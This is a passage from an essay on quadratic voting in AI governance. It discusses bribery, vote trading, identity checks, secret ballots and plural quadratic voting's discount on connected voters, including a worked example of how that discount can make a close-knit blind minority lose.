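However, the ban covers only deals between the models. If each model votes on behalf of a real person, people can agree beforehand on what to tell their models, or take money to give a particular instruction. If the models vote without instructions, the operator decides how to simulate everyone and has more power than any briber. Copies of one model may also vote as a bloc without communicating. If they share a mistaken idea of what blind users want, their votes will all be wrong in the same way.

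Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, review 118 papers and conclude that there is still no unified approach to security for AI agents that help run blockchains. They note that one can formally verify a simple rule-based bot, but that current proof systems can't verify a language model with 13 billion parameters.

### Checking who the voters are

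An identity check makes multiple accounts harder to create. Each person shows that they are real, for instance with an official document or a biometric scan. The platform then checks that they haven't already registered before issuing one account with one budget. Sharma and colleagues suggest biometrics or physical ID as possible solutions, perhaps with a reward for taking part, as well as reputation scores.

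Such checks, like requirements to prove membership in an affected group, can exclude the people they should protect. Some people have no suitable document, and a blind person can have difficulty with a face scan that requires users to line themselves up in a frame.

Even a perfect identity check doesn't prevent vote trading or bribery, because the people involved are real. *DAO Decentralization* argues that a large token holder can get around quadratic voting even when the identity system is robust.

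### Making bought votes unverifiable

A secret ballot discourages bribery by preventing the buyer from checking how someone voted. The voter submits an encrypted ballot, and the system publishes the totals with evidence that it counted correctly. The voter keeps nothing that could show anyone else how they voted. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay, because a voter can take the money and still vote as they like.

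Even if the organizers remove names from the published ballots, a briber can still check whether sellers voted as agreed. There are 176,851 ways to divide 100 whole tokens among four options, so the briber could ask each seller for a different odd split, such as 61, 22, 14 and 3, and look for it among the ballots. The organizers should therefore publish only totals. In a group of 20, even totals can reveal cheating, because if the briber's option gets no votes, every seller must have broken the deal.

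The Inclusive.AI team chose Snapshot for its transparency, but the signatures that let outsiders check a vote can also help a briber if the choices are visible. Snapshot has since moved toward more secrecy. *B-Privacy* (2025), a paper on privacy in weighted voting, cites a 2022 announcement of "shielded" voting for Snapshot and a 2025 announcement of a permanent version.

Secrecy also hinders vote trading, because partners can't check whether the others voted as agreed. This applies both to the alliance of blind and deaf users and to the companies working against them. Alliances based on trust might survive, which would favor close communities over people connected only by a deal.

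### Discounting votes from connected people

The newest defense changes how votes are counted to account for coordination among voters. Plurality's *⿻ Voting*, a chapter of an online book coauthored by an inventor of quadratic voting, explains that the square-root rule is ideal only when voters act independently. Independent votes partly cancel one another out, so 10,000 of them have about as much influence as 100 votes that all go the same way. If voters coordinate, the rule gives them too much power.

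Plural quadratic voting reduces the weight of votes from people with social connections. In a simple version, the system would:

1. Record connections between voters, such as membership in the same organization.
2. Estimate from these how closely the voters coordinate.
3. Add together some or all of the tokens of connected voters before taking the square root.

A full discount removes the four trading partners' entire advantage. If each puts 25 tokens on a question, the system takes the square root of the combined 100 tokens, giving them 10 votes in total instead of 20. One partner putting 100 tokens on the question alone would also have cast 10. The discount would usually be partial, depending on how strongly the partners are connected.

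In its application for a research grant, Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI* (2023), the Inclusive.AI team proposed testing plural quadratic voting for AI decisions with diverse groups of users. Neither the image study nor the video study used it.

Related methods exist for quadratic funding. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, proposed versions that resist collusion. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, blame problems at a crowdfunding platform on its old formula, which treated people as isolated and selfish, and present a new one that accounts for connections between people. The same three researchers suggest in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (2024) that the approach could also guide decisions about AI alignment. But a funding round can give every project some money, while a vote has one winner,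 so a discount that would only shrink a grant could make a minority lose the vote.

This is a serious problem for a close-knit minority. In the earlier example with two questions, 30 strongly affected people beat 70 others by 300 votes to 221. Suppose the 30 are blind users who know one another through an association, and the system treats them as 15 connected pairs. Each pair has 200 tokens and casts √200, or about 14 votes, so the group gets only 212 votes and loses. If the system treated all 30 as a single voter, they would cast 55 votes. The 70 keep their 221 votes because they share no association, even though they all vote the same way.

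Plurality describes the discount on "previously affiliated groups" as an advantage because it stops the same factions from winning every time and rewards support that crosses old divisions. That is reasonable if the faction is a dominant majority, but blind users would have to find allies among people with less at stake. The discount also requires a record of who knows whom, and a group that wants to cheat can keep its connections out of the record.
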